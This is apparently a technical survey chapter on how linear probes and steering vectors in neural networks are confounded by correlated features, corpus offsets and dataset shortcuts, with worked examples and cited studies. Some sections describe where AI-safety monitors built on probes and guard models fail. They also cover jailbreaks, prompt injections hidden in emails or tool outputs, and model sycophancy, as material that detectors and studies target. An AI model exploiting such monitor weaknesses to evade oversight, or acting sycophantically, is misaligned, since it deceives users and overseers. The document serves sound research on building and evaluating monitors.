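In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can do with correlated features alone. They trained probes on ResNet50, an image model, for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. They then collected 50 images without horses that the horse probe had classified as containing one. A second probe learned to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses, so its training data contained no horses.

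The second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, averaged over all the objects, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% by chance. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar surroundings, was 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from features that merely appear alongside the object. The experiment may overstate this, because they chose the false positives by their scores on the first probe, so the second direction would resemble the first to some extent whatever the first had learned. But the gap of only seven points shows that accuracy is a poor way to tell a probe for an object from a probe for its usual surroundings.

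They also found that logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 objects, because each activation had far more coordinates than there were images. Many directions can do this, and without a penalty on the weights, which one is chosen depends partly on the optimisation algorithm.

### A planted topic and contrastive projection

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how an unbalanced topic affects a steering direction. Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations while it writes, to make a concept appear in the text. Researchers fit these vectors from class averages, much as they fit probes.

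One experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, with the texts grouped into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics. In another of the same size, about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Directions were fitted by grand-mean centring, which subtracts the average of all the class averages from the average of the target class.

A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

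| Method, fitted on the unbalanced data | Score | Cosine with topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean centring | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive projection | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Removal of the known topic direction | 0.583 | 0 |

Grand-mean centring scored 0.565 on the balanced data, so the unbalanced topic lowered its score by 46%. Contrastive projection kept 88% of its balanced score without using any topic labels. The last method uses topic labels and has a cosine of 0 by construction.

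Contrastive projection compares how much different classes vary along each direction. It has four steps:

1. Average the activations of each class, then average these class averages to obtain a common centre.
2. For each class, compute the scatter along every direction, meaning the average squared distance of its activations from that centre.
3. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other classes from the scatter of the target class, and keep the k directions with the largest results.
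4. Take the vector from the centre to the target class's average, and discard the part of it that lies outside those k directions.

In matrix form, the k directions are the leading eigenvectors of

S(target) − r · average of S(other classes)

where S is a class's scatter matrix. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the target class has a scatter of 5 along the concept direction and the other classes have an average of 1. Along the topic direction, the target has 9 and the others 10. With r = 1, the results are 4 and −1. If k is 1, the method keeps the concept direction and turns a vector such as (1, 2.4) into (1, 0). The topic drops out because the other classes also vary by topic.

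This reasoning requires several other classes. With only "true" and "false" in the running example, both classes have the same scatter in every direction, including a scatter of 4 along the source direction before noise. With r = 1, the subtraction therefore gives zero in every direction, and the method gives no reason to choose the concept over the source. A researcher would have to add texts about other concepts from both A and B. In a separate test on 20 AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues found that adding 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and that the score was lower with 50 than with 20.

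The scores also measure steering rather than detection. A direction that contains the topic spoils steered text by bringing the topic into the output. The cosines are more relevant to probing because they describe the direction itself, but they come from a small experiment with one planted topic.

### Erasing the source from the activations

The researcher can change the activations instead of correcting the direction, so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the source from them, and then fit the probe. This is called linear concept erasure, and here the concept to erase is the source. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes predictive methods, which train classifiers, from methods based on covariance.

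In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the source, removes the classifier's direction from every activation, and trains another classifier on what remains. The researcher repeats these steps until a new classifier performs at about chance.

INLP can erase the wanted concept when label and source are correlated. Suppose the first round in the running example removes exactly g. Falsehood still predicts the source 80% of the time, so the second classifier will find c, and the second round will remove it.

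Even the first round may remove part of the falsehood signal along with the source. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructs a case where it is as easy as possible for a probe to use only the features of its own concept, and the trained probe still gives some weight to other features. The direction of a source classifier may therefore include features that track falsehood.

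The covariance-based method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids repeated training. It calculates the smallest change to the activations, by average squared distance, that gives both sources the same average activation. With μ as the overall average activation and Σ as the covariance matrix, the new activation is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the activation and rescales it so that the data vary equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part along the line between the two source averages. The last step converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original activation. With two sources, LEACE removes at most one direction.

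When the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the source better than a constant guess, as measured by logistic loss or the other usual convex loss functions. This guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and to the data used for fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to 85 pairs of facial attributes in image embeddings. On unseen images, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90.

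*LEACE* (2023) also describes a version for when the researcher knows the source of every text to be transformed. This version subtracts from each activation the part that a linear regression predicts from the source. With two sources, this is the same as subtracting each source's average activation and adding back the overall average, so a direction fitted afterwards is again parallel to c.

### Why erasure should take the label into account

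Ordinary LEACE gives the two sources the same average on every linear score. But chat statements are more often false than encyclopaedia sentences, so a good falsehood score should have a higher average on chat statements. LEACE can make the averages equal only by lowering the scores of chat statements relative to those of encyclopaedia sentences.

In the two-dimensional example, erasure leaves only one linear score, which is the first original coordinate minus 0.15 times the second.

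| Statement | Score after LEACE | Score after erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|
| True, encyclopaedia | 0 | 0 |
| False, encyclopaedia | 1 | 1 |
| True, chat | −0.6 | 0 |
| False, chat | 0.4 | 1 |

After LEACE, both sources have the same average, 0.2, as the method requires. With the same noise as before, the AUROC within each source remains 0.92, but on the pooled statements it falls to 0.79. It falls because false chat statements and true encyclopaedia sentences are now only 0.4 apart.

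He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the label and the source are correlated and the activations still contain a linear signal for the label, the sources cannot have equal average activations both overall and within each label. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages only within each label. In the example, it removes g and leaves c.

The test used a medical image model's embeddings of chest X-rays. The target label was pneumothorax (air around the lung), and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to drain the air. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pneumothorax.

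| Probe | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

As in the worked example, most of the linear probe's drop in performance under LEACE (73%) came from pairs in which only one image had a tube. The neural network's performance dropped little because the information about pneumothorax remained in a form it could use.

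The benefit depends on how closely the label and the unwanted feature are linked. In the third of facial-attribute pairs with the strongest links, erasure within each label removed about two thirds of this kind of loss. In the third with the weakest links, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This evidence comes only from images, although the algebra also applies to a language model's activations.

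Erasure within each label also needs enough examples of the rarer combinations of label and source. The X-ray study had only about 100 images showing a tube without pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. After erasure within each label, a linear classifier could still detect tubes in unseen images without pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.608 after ordinary LEACE. If each source contains only one label, the rarer combinations don't exist and the direction can't be estimated.

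## Scoring a second corpus with the fitted direction

Weighting, within-source differences and erasure correct for sources the researcher had when fitting the direction, but the scored corpus usually comes from another source. Even if the direction still ranks its statements correctly, their scores may all be higher or lower than those of similar statements in the fitting corpus.

The pooled difference of averages from the running example shows how large this effect can be. It was (1, 2.4), which points mostly towards chat because most of the false statements were chat. Scaled to length 1, it is w = (0.38, 0.92), where the first number is the concept component and the second is the source component.

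### How the offset arises

The average raw projection of a corpus equals the projection of its average activation. If μ₁ is the average activation in the fitting corpus and μ₂ the average in the scored corpus, the average scores differ by

offset = w·(μ₂ − μ₁)

Now let π be the share of false statements in a corpus, c the change in activations that accompanies falsehood, and r the average contribution of everything else, such as format, topic and length. Then μ = r + πc, and

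offset = (π₂ − π₁)(w·c) + w·(r₂ − r₁)

The researcher wants to know π₂ − π₁ but can only measure the total. In the example, w·c is 0.38, so if half the encyclopaedia sentences are false and true ones score 0, the encyclopaedia sentences average 0.19. Suppose a second corpus averages 0.38. All its statements could be false, or half could be false, as in the encyclopaedia, and its texts could lie 0.21 units further along the source axis, which also adds 0.19.

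Suppose a third corpus, C, contains news reports. It has the same share of false statements as the encyclopaedia, but its centre lies 1.3 units along the source axis, about a third of the way from the encyclopaedia to the chat corpus. This shift raises the score of every news statement by 0.92 × 1.3 ≈ 1.2, about three times the gap between true and false statements.

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
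| True, encyclopaedia | 0 |
| False, encyclopaedia | 0.38 |
| True, news | 1.20 |
| False, news | 1.58 |

If the researcher sets the cutoff at 0.19, midway between the encyclopaedia scores, the probe classifies every news statement as false. Adding the noise from the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, barely helps, since 98% of the true news statements still score above the cutoff.

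An offset of 1.2 means that something other than the share of false statements has changed, because going from no false statements to all false statements would raise the average by only 0.38. This check assumes that falsehood adds the same amount to the score in both corpora, and it is inconclusive for offsets smaller than 0.38, which a change in the share alone could produce.

The direction (1, 0), which came from the within-source differences, ignores the source axis and would produce no offset here. But it ignores only the kind of difference that separates encyclopaedia text from chat. News reports may also differ from both in the first coordinate.

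### Which measures the offset spoils

The effect is most visible in accuracy at a cutoff carried over from the first corpus. That accuracy falls to 50% if half the news statements are false. Comparing average scores is also misleading, because the news appears to contain more falsehood even when both corpora have the same share of false statements.

AUROC within the news corpus doesn't change, because the offset adds the same 1.2 to every statement's score. If the two corpora are pooled before computing AUROC, the offset does affect the result, because some pairs then consist of a false encyclopaedia sentence and a true news statement. The table assumes corpora of equal size and omits the noise, so AUROC within each corpus is 1.

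| False in encyclopaedia | False in news | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.99 |

The same probe can therefore look excellent or worse than chance, depending on which corpus contains more false statements. Researchers should compute AUROC separately for each corpus and average the results if they need a single number.

Carried-over cutoffs also fail in practice. Sadhu and colleagues built a probe to detect violations of regulations and found that a direction could work in a new domain even when its cutoff did not. At their usual operating point, which catches 95% of violations, using a fixed cutoff across domains raised the false-positive rate to 77–94%. They therefore reuse the direction but reset the cutoff for each domain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar problem for classifiers of malicious prompts, where the best cutoff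 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets left out of training.

Operators often set a monitor's cutoff so that it flags a chosen share, say 1%, of a sample of harmless text. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses "calibration transfer" to mean a cutoff's ability to keep that false-positive rate on other harmless text. It warns that what real users type can differ substantially from curated instructions, so a rate measured on curated instructions may not hold after deployment.

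### A transfer test on sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah removed the offset in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They distinguished three kinds: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. They ran Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts, of which three gave the model a sycophantic persona and one was neutral.

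Jain and colleagues' probes might have detected the wording of the persona prompts. To test this, they wrote 80 scenarios without any persona prompt. In 60 of them, the situation itself supplied the pressure. A vulnerable person wanted reassurance in 20, agreement would bring recognition in another 20, and an angry person threatened retaliation in the third 20. The remaining 20 scenarios were neutral.

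They applied the probes fitted on the persona data to these scenarios in two ways. In the raw test, they rescaled all activations with the means and standard deviations of the persona data. In the standardised test, they rescaled each dataset with its own, so both had a mean of zero. The rest of the procedure was the same.

| Accuracy | Chance | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 30 | Layer 34 |
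|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, raw | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Three classes, standardised | 0.333 | 0.450 | 0.583 | 0.817 | 0.650 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Four classes, raw | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.263 |
| Four classes, standardised | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.350 |

Raw accuracy was close to chance at most layers, which is what a probe would get if it put nearly every scenario in one class. Standardising raised three-class accuracy at every layer, from 0.450 to 0.817 at layer 22. A researcher who ran only the raw test might have concluded that the probes had learned nothing except the persona prompts.

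The three-class results come from only 60 scenarios, so 0.817 means 49 correct answers and 0.450 means 27. Layer 22 is also the best of six layers, and the next best reached 0.650. Jain and colleagues attribute the offset to the persona prompt, but the 80 scenarios were also new texts, so the test can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the texts. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from subtracting the average and how much from dividing by the standard deviation.

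Adding the neutral class made the results much worse, possibly because "neutral" means different things in the two datasets. In the persona data, it means a neutral system prompt in a situation that still involves pressure, while in the new scenarios it means there is no pressure.

### What standardising cannot repair

The transferred probe's accuracy of 0.817 is still well below the cross-validated accuracy of 1.000 that Jain and colleagues obtained at layer 22 by training a new three-class probe on the persona-free scenarios. They explain that centring removes only a constant shift, so if the persona prompt also rotates the directions that distinguish the classes, the rotation remains. The cosines between the class-average directions in the two datasets were only 0.08 to 0.12, which is consistent with such a rotation.

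*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives the effect of such a rotation for a simple case, in which a probe for shape learns from red objects and then scores blue ones. Let u₂ be the difference between the two class averages in the second corpus, and θ the angle between u₂ and w. If w has length 1, the class averages differ along w by

w·u₂ = |u₂| cos θ

Centring the second corpus leaves this gap unchanged. The gap is zero at a right angle, and the ranking reverses at larger angles. A moderate rotation shrinks the gap only slightly, because the cosine of 35° is 0.82.

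Tsatsos (2026) measured rotations of this size in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitting probes for harmful requests on four base models and applying them to later models trained from each base. The directions had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the same collection of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos applied the base model's averages and standard deviations unchanged to the later models, as in the raw sycophancy test. The resulting offset did not affect AUROC, because it does not change the ranking of scores within one set of prompts. That study changed the model rather than the corpus, but the geometry is the same.

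The gap also has to be large relative to the variation among texts of the same class. The 2026 paper *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* examined both conditions in image models that identify the type of a brain scan. It compared the directions separating scan types in new datasets with those in the training datasets. Models transferred better when these directions agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.60 over 110 combinations of model and dataset. But two models whose directions agreed well were only 84% and 86% accurate within datasets, because the gaps between scan types were small relative to the variation within each type.

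Centring also leaves differences in scale in place. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe to predict properties of images in one visual style, then tested it on another. Its predictions had average correlations of 0.38 and 0.53 with the true values, depending on the training style. But R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was −58.8 even after they centred each style. The predictions rose and fell with the true values to some extent, but their scale was far off. Rescaling the probe's output on half the images in the new style raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31 for the two directions of transfer.

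### When centring removes the answer

Subtracting each corpus's average activation removes the whole offset, including the part caused by falsehood. For the example, the scores become:

| Share of false statements | Average | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.34 | 0.04 |

Every corpus now has an average score of zero, so comparing averages can't show which one contains more false statements. Counting the statements that score above zero doesn't help either. With the same noise as before, the probe classifies about 50% of statements as false in both the corpus with 10% false statements and the one with 90%.

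A corpus with a single label is the extreme case. If a researcher centres a collection of entirely true statements, about half will score above zero and the probe will label the rest "false". Standardising can make this split look more convincing, because the standard deviation in such a corpus reflects only noise and unrelated variation, and dividing by it stretches these to the same spread as a standardised mixed corpus.

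Centring is therefore justified when the researcher has good reason to believe both corpora contain the concept in the same proportion. The sycophancy data meet this condition because the classes were equally common in both datasets by design, but equal proportions are rarely guaranteed in real chat logs. Centring is harmless but unnecessary if the researcher only wants to rank statements within one corpus by their scores along a fixed w.

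Centring also requires a batch of texts from the second corpus. A monitor that scores replies as they arrive has to use an average from earlier traffic, which becomes outdated when the users or topics change. The average of a small batch is uncertain. With 25 statements and the example's noise, its standard error is at least 0.1, about a quarter of the gap between true and false. Centring also lets the test texts affect their own scores, so the researcher should report which texts were used to calculate the average.

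### Anchors, contrasts and neutral baselines

The most direct alternative is to label some examples in the second corpus and see where true and false statements score there. In the news corpus, the two groups would average about 1.2 and 1.58, and the researcher could move the cutoff to the midpoint, 1.39.

A few labels are often enough to reset a cutoff. With seven true and seven false anchors and the example's noise, the new cutoff has a standard error of 0.13, which is small compared with the shift of 1.2 that it corrects. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applied a detector for dialogues to records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The AUROC was 0.87. At the original cutoff, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of violations found, was 0.67. Resetting the cutoff with about 14 labelled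 examples brought the F1 score close to its best possible value.

Sadhu and colleagues report larger gains for guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Qwen3Guard ranked compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 was only 0.158 at its own cutoff. Setting a new cutoff with ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804.

Anchors also allow an estimate of how common falsehood is:

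π₂ = (average of all scores − average of true anchors) / (average of false anchors − average of true anchors)

If the news statements average 1.24, this gives (1.24 − 1.20) / (1.58 − 1.20), or about 10%. But the estimate needs far more labels than the cutoff does. With 100 true and 100 false anchors, its standard error in the example is about 12 percentage points. Labelling 200 random statements and counting the false ones would give a standard error of about 2 points, so the probe doesn't help here. It is more useful when the gap between the anchor means is large relative to the noise.

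The anchors have to be typical of the corpus, because a researcher who labels only blatant falsehoods will put the cutoff too high. If only 10% of the statements are false, a researcher sampling at random will need to label about 70 to find seven false ones.

Researchers who don't need absolute scores can compare two groups within one corpus. Suppose the question is whether an assistant makes more false claims after a user objects to its first answer. The researcher can compare the average scores of replies with and without an objection, all from the same chat logs:

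w·μ(objection) − w·μ(no objection)

Anything the two groups share cancels, including the difference between chat and encyclopaedia. The remaining difference may still include other effects of the objection, such as longer or more apologetic replies. The researcher could repeat the contrast in a second set of chat logs and compare the signs. Comparing the sizes would require evidence that falsehood changes the score by the same amount in both sets.

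A matched neutral baseline takes the contrast down to single texts. Jain and colleagues did this in their main analysis, in which every situation also occurred with a neutral system prompt. They subtracted one activation from the other:

d = x(situation with persona) − x(same situation, neutral prompt)

Before the subtraction, activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99. This was almost the same as the cosine for one persona in two different situations, so the raw activations seemed to contain hardly any difference between the personas. After the subtraction, the average differences for the three personas had cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 with one another.

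The method requires a neutral version of each text that does not differ in any other way that affects the score. For a statement in a chat, the researcher could keep the conversation and replace the statement with an uncontroversial one of similar length. The neutral texts themselves all become zero after the subtraction, so a classifier will recognise them perfectly, and the researcher shouldn't count this as a success.

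### Vector length and a few large coordinates

With w scaled to length 1, the raw projection of an activation x is

w·x = |x| cos θ

where |x| is the length, or norm, of the activation and θ its angle to w. A text can therefore get a high score because its activation points towards w or because it is long. Dividing by the norm leaves the cosine, which depends only on the angle.

Unlike an offset, this division can change the ranking within a corpus. An activation with a score of 2 and a norm of 4 gets a cosine of 0.5, while one with a score of 1.5 and a norm of 2 gets 0.75. A researcher can compute both the raw score and the cosine to see whether norms affect the result. Sadhu and colleagues compared them and found that they performed equally well, while the norm alone was near chance.

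Cosines are also convenient for comparing directions from different methods. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used them instead of projections in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* because the methods they compared produced scores on different scales.

Cosine similarity doesn't remove a corpus's average activation, so it can mislead when that average is large. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), the cosine is −1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare this to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are.

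They found that subtracting the overall average reduced the average cosine between the centres of two clusters of activations from 0.362 to 0.002 in the small language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model. The raw sycophancy activations, with cosines of 0.99, are a stronger case of the same problem. When researchers report that two corpora or concepts have similar directions, readers should therefore check whether the cosine compares raw activations or differences between averages.

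Brzozowski and Chung also object to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. A model's activation coordinates are largely arbitrary, so rescaling them separately adds an assumption that centring alone doesn't need. But Tsatsos standardises coordinates so that none dominates merely because its values are large, and in many language models some values are very large.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied these values in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction because a few coordinates had extreme values at certain token positions, often including the first. Excluding the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%.

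Their experiments concern another tool, but such values can also affect a probe that averages over tokens. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and zero at every other token, and its weight in w is 0.01. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the coordinate averages 50 and adds 0.5 to the score. In a chat transcript of 200 tokens, it averages 5 and adds 0.05. This difference of 0.45 comes entirely from text length and is larger than the true-false gap in the example.

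Researchers can find this problem by plotting activation norms by token position and listing the coordinates that contribute most to w·(μ₂ − μ₁). If the extreme values occur only at the first token, leaving that token out is enough. Otherwise, they can estimate the dominant direction on the fitting corpus, remove it from the activations of both corpora and refit the probe. Delisle and Tan similarly remove the dominant direction before training their models. Removing this direction may also remove some of the probe's signal, so researchers should compare its AUROC on the fitting corpus before and after.

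### Emotion vectors on natural text

The highest score in a corpus is even harder to interpret than its average. Hollowell (2026) examined this in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, while repeating part of a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who had found vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell looked for vectors for the same emotions in Gemma 2 27B, a model without chat training.

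Hollowell computed the vectors from 205,200 short stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each depicting one emotion. For every emotion, he averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce unrelated content, he ran 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through Gemma, found the directions that accounted for half the variance in their activations, and removed these directions from every vector.

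He then scored 25.1 million tokens of chat logs and other natural text. Many of the strongest activations were on words with no emotional meaning. For "desperate" and "surprised", they were often on contractions such as "don't" and "didn't", or on citation and figure tokens. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both.

Hollowell classified the highest-scoring token for each vector. In 52.6% of cases it was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space or a function word. Many of the numerals came from anonymised names such as "NAME_1" in emotional passages. When the top 20 documents for each emotion were pooled, 148 contained the word for their emotion, but that word was the highest-scoring token in only nine of them.

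To see how much of this was specific to the emotion vectors, Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same procedure. Their peaks fell on such tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in this comparison. Extreme scores in this corpus therefore tend to fall on odd tokens whatever the direction. Without the control, a reader could have taken the 52.6% as evidence that the vectors don't represent emotions.

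Hollowell reports that the top-scoring passages generally had suitable emotional content, even when their highest-scoring token did not. For a falsehood probe, this suggests averaging the scores over each whole statement before looking for the most suspicious ones. Taking the maximum would also favour long texts, because they have more tokens that might produce an extreme score.

Hollowell also compared each vector's scores on its own stories with its scores on natural text. For all 171 emotions, the stories scored higher, by at least 1.01 and typically about 2 standard deviations of the natural-text scores. But the stories are fiction written by Claude, so the difference includes an offset between fiction and natural text:

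w·(μ(own stories) − μ(natural)) = w·(μ(own stories) − μ(all stories)) + w·(μ(all stories) − μ(natural))

The last term, the offset between the two kinds of text, can't be the reason all 171 differences are positive. Before scaling, each vector is an emotion's average minus the overall average, so the vectors add up to zero, and an offset that raises some emotions' scores must lower others. The offset can still change the size of any one difference, such as the 3.86 standard deviations for "playful" or the values below 1.2 for "upset". Comparing new stories about an emotion with new stories about other emotions on the same topics would remove the offset.

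## Testing on whole datasets the probe has never seen

A probe may get a good AUROC on one new corpus only because that corpus is easy. For example, a probe fitted on encyclopaedia sentences might rank news reports well and chat statements badly, and a researcher who tested it only on news would overrate it. A researcher with several labelled datasets can hold out each one in turn as the new corpus.

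### Leaving one dataset out, and the transfer matrix

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a researcher holds out each dataset in turn, fits a probe on all the others and computes its AUROC on the held-out one. The scaling, the layer and any other choice based on data must also come from the other datasets. The study of nine learner corpora described earlier used this procedure.

A transfer matrix also requires K probes, but each one is trained on a single dataset and then tested on all of them. The matrix has one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. The values below are invented, and the last row adds the leave-one-dataset-out results for comparison.

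| Fitted on | Encyclopaedia | News | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| News | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Chat | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| The other two datasets | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The last row estimates how well a probe fitted on all the available data would do on a new dataset. The matrix shows which datasets share a direction. Here, the result of 0.88 on news depends on having a similar dataset in the pool. A probe fitted on the encyclopaedia alone already reaches 0.86 on news, while one fitted on chat reaches only 0.70.

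The diagonal values, which come from held-out examples of the dataset the probe was fitted on, are needed to interpret the others. Chat's leave-one-dataset-out score is only 0.61, but its diagonal value of 0.91 shows that a probe can read the label there, so the low score reflects poor transfer from the other datasets.

### Fomin's test on malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to detectors of malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful information and attempts to extract a secret password. They also include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. The benign prompts include company emails and ordinary instructions.

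The main probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taken at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test sets, and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Fomin merged one very small dataset into another that used the same system prompt, so the test with whole datasets held out has 17 folds.

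Three other models showed a similar or larger gap.

| Model | Cross-validation | Datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded values in the last row differ by 16.9 points rather than 16.5, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

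Six of the datasets have an official test split, which allows a comparison for each. The first column of figures gives the probe's accuracy when it has trained on other examples from the same dataset, and the second gives its accuracy when it has not.

| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
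| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, which could explain small gaps such as the last two but is unlikely to explain the large ones.

The kind of attack does not predict which datasets a probe will do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe detected 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. For InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B.

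*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets. On the seven held-out datasets that contain both labels, a linear probe averaged 0.814, down from 0.998 in cross-validation, and the best of five probe designs averaged 0.918. Fomin also took part in the earlier study and many of the datasets are the same, so this is not an independent replication.

### Features that depend on one dataset

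Fomin suspected that the probes had learned to recognise datasets. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the final-layer activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable pattern in the text.

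To see whether the malicious-prompt probe relied on such information, Fomin fitted it on the autoencoder's features and checked how leaving out a dataset changed each feature's weight. If w(j) is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w(j, −i) its weight in the probe fitted without dataset i, then its coefficient retention is

r(j) = the smallest value of w(j, −i) / w(j) over all datasets i

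Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 in nearly every refit, and 0.5 in the refit without the Enron emails. Its retention is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. A negative value means the weight changes sign when some dataset is left out.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this definition on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it was 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

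The measure can identify unreliable features that look sound on the pooled data. Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have passed a simple comparison of the two classes. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains injections in tool output, a feature that responds to those injections detects a real attack but will still lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Low values also become more likely as the number of datasets grows, because retention is the minimum across refits and a single unusual refit can lower it.

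In the most direct test of whether the shortcuts cause the gap, Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features. AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts are the cause.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how each changed the overall result with datasets held out.

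| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the two labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Train against a classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
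| Set the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, whereas the gaps of 8.0 and 8.4 points are in AUROC, so we can't say what fraction of the gap any remedy closed, but none made a large difference. Fomin also found no settings for adversarial training (+0.4) that both improved the total and gave stable results across random seeds.

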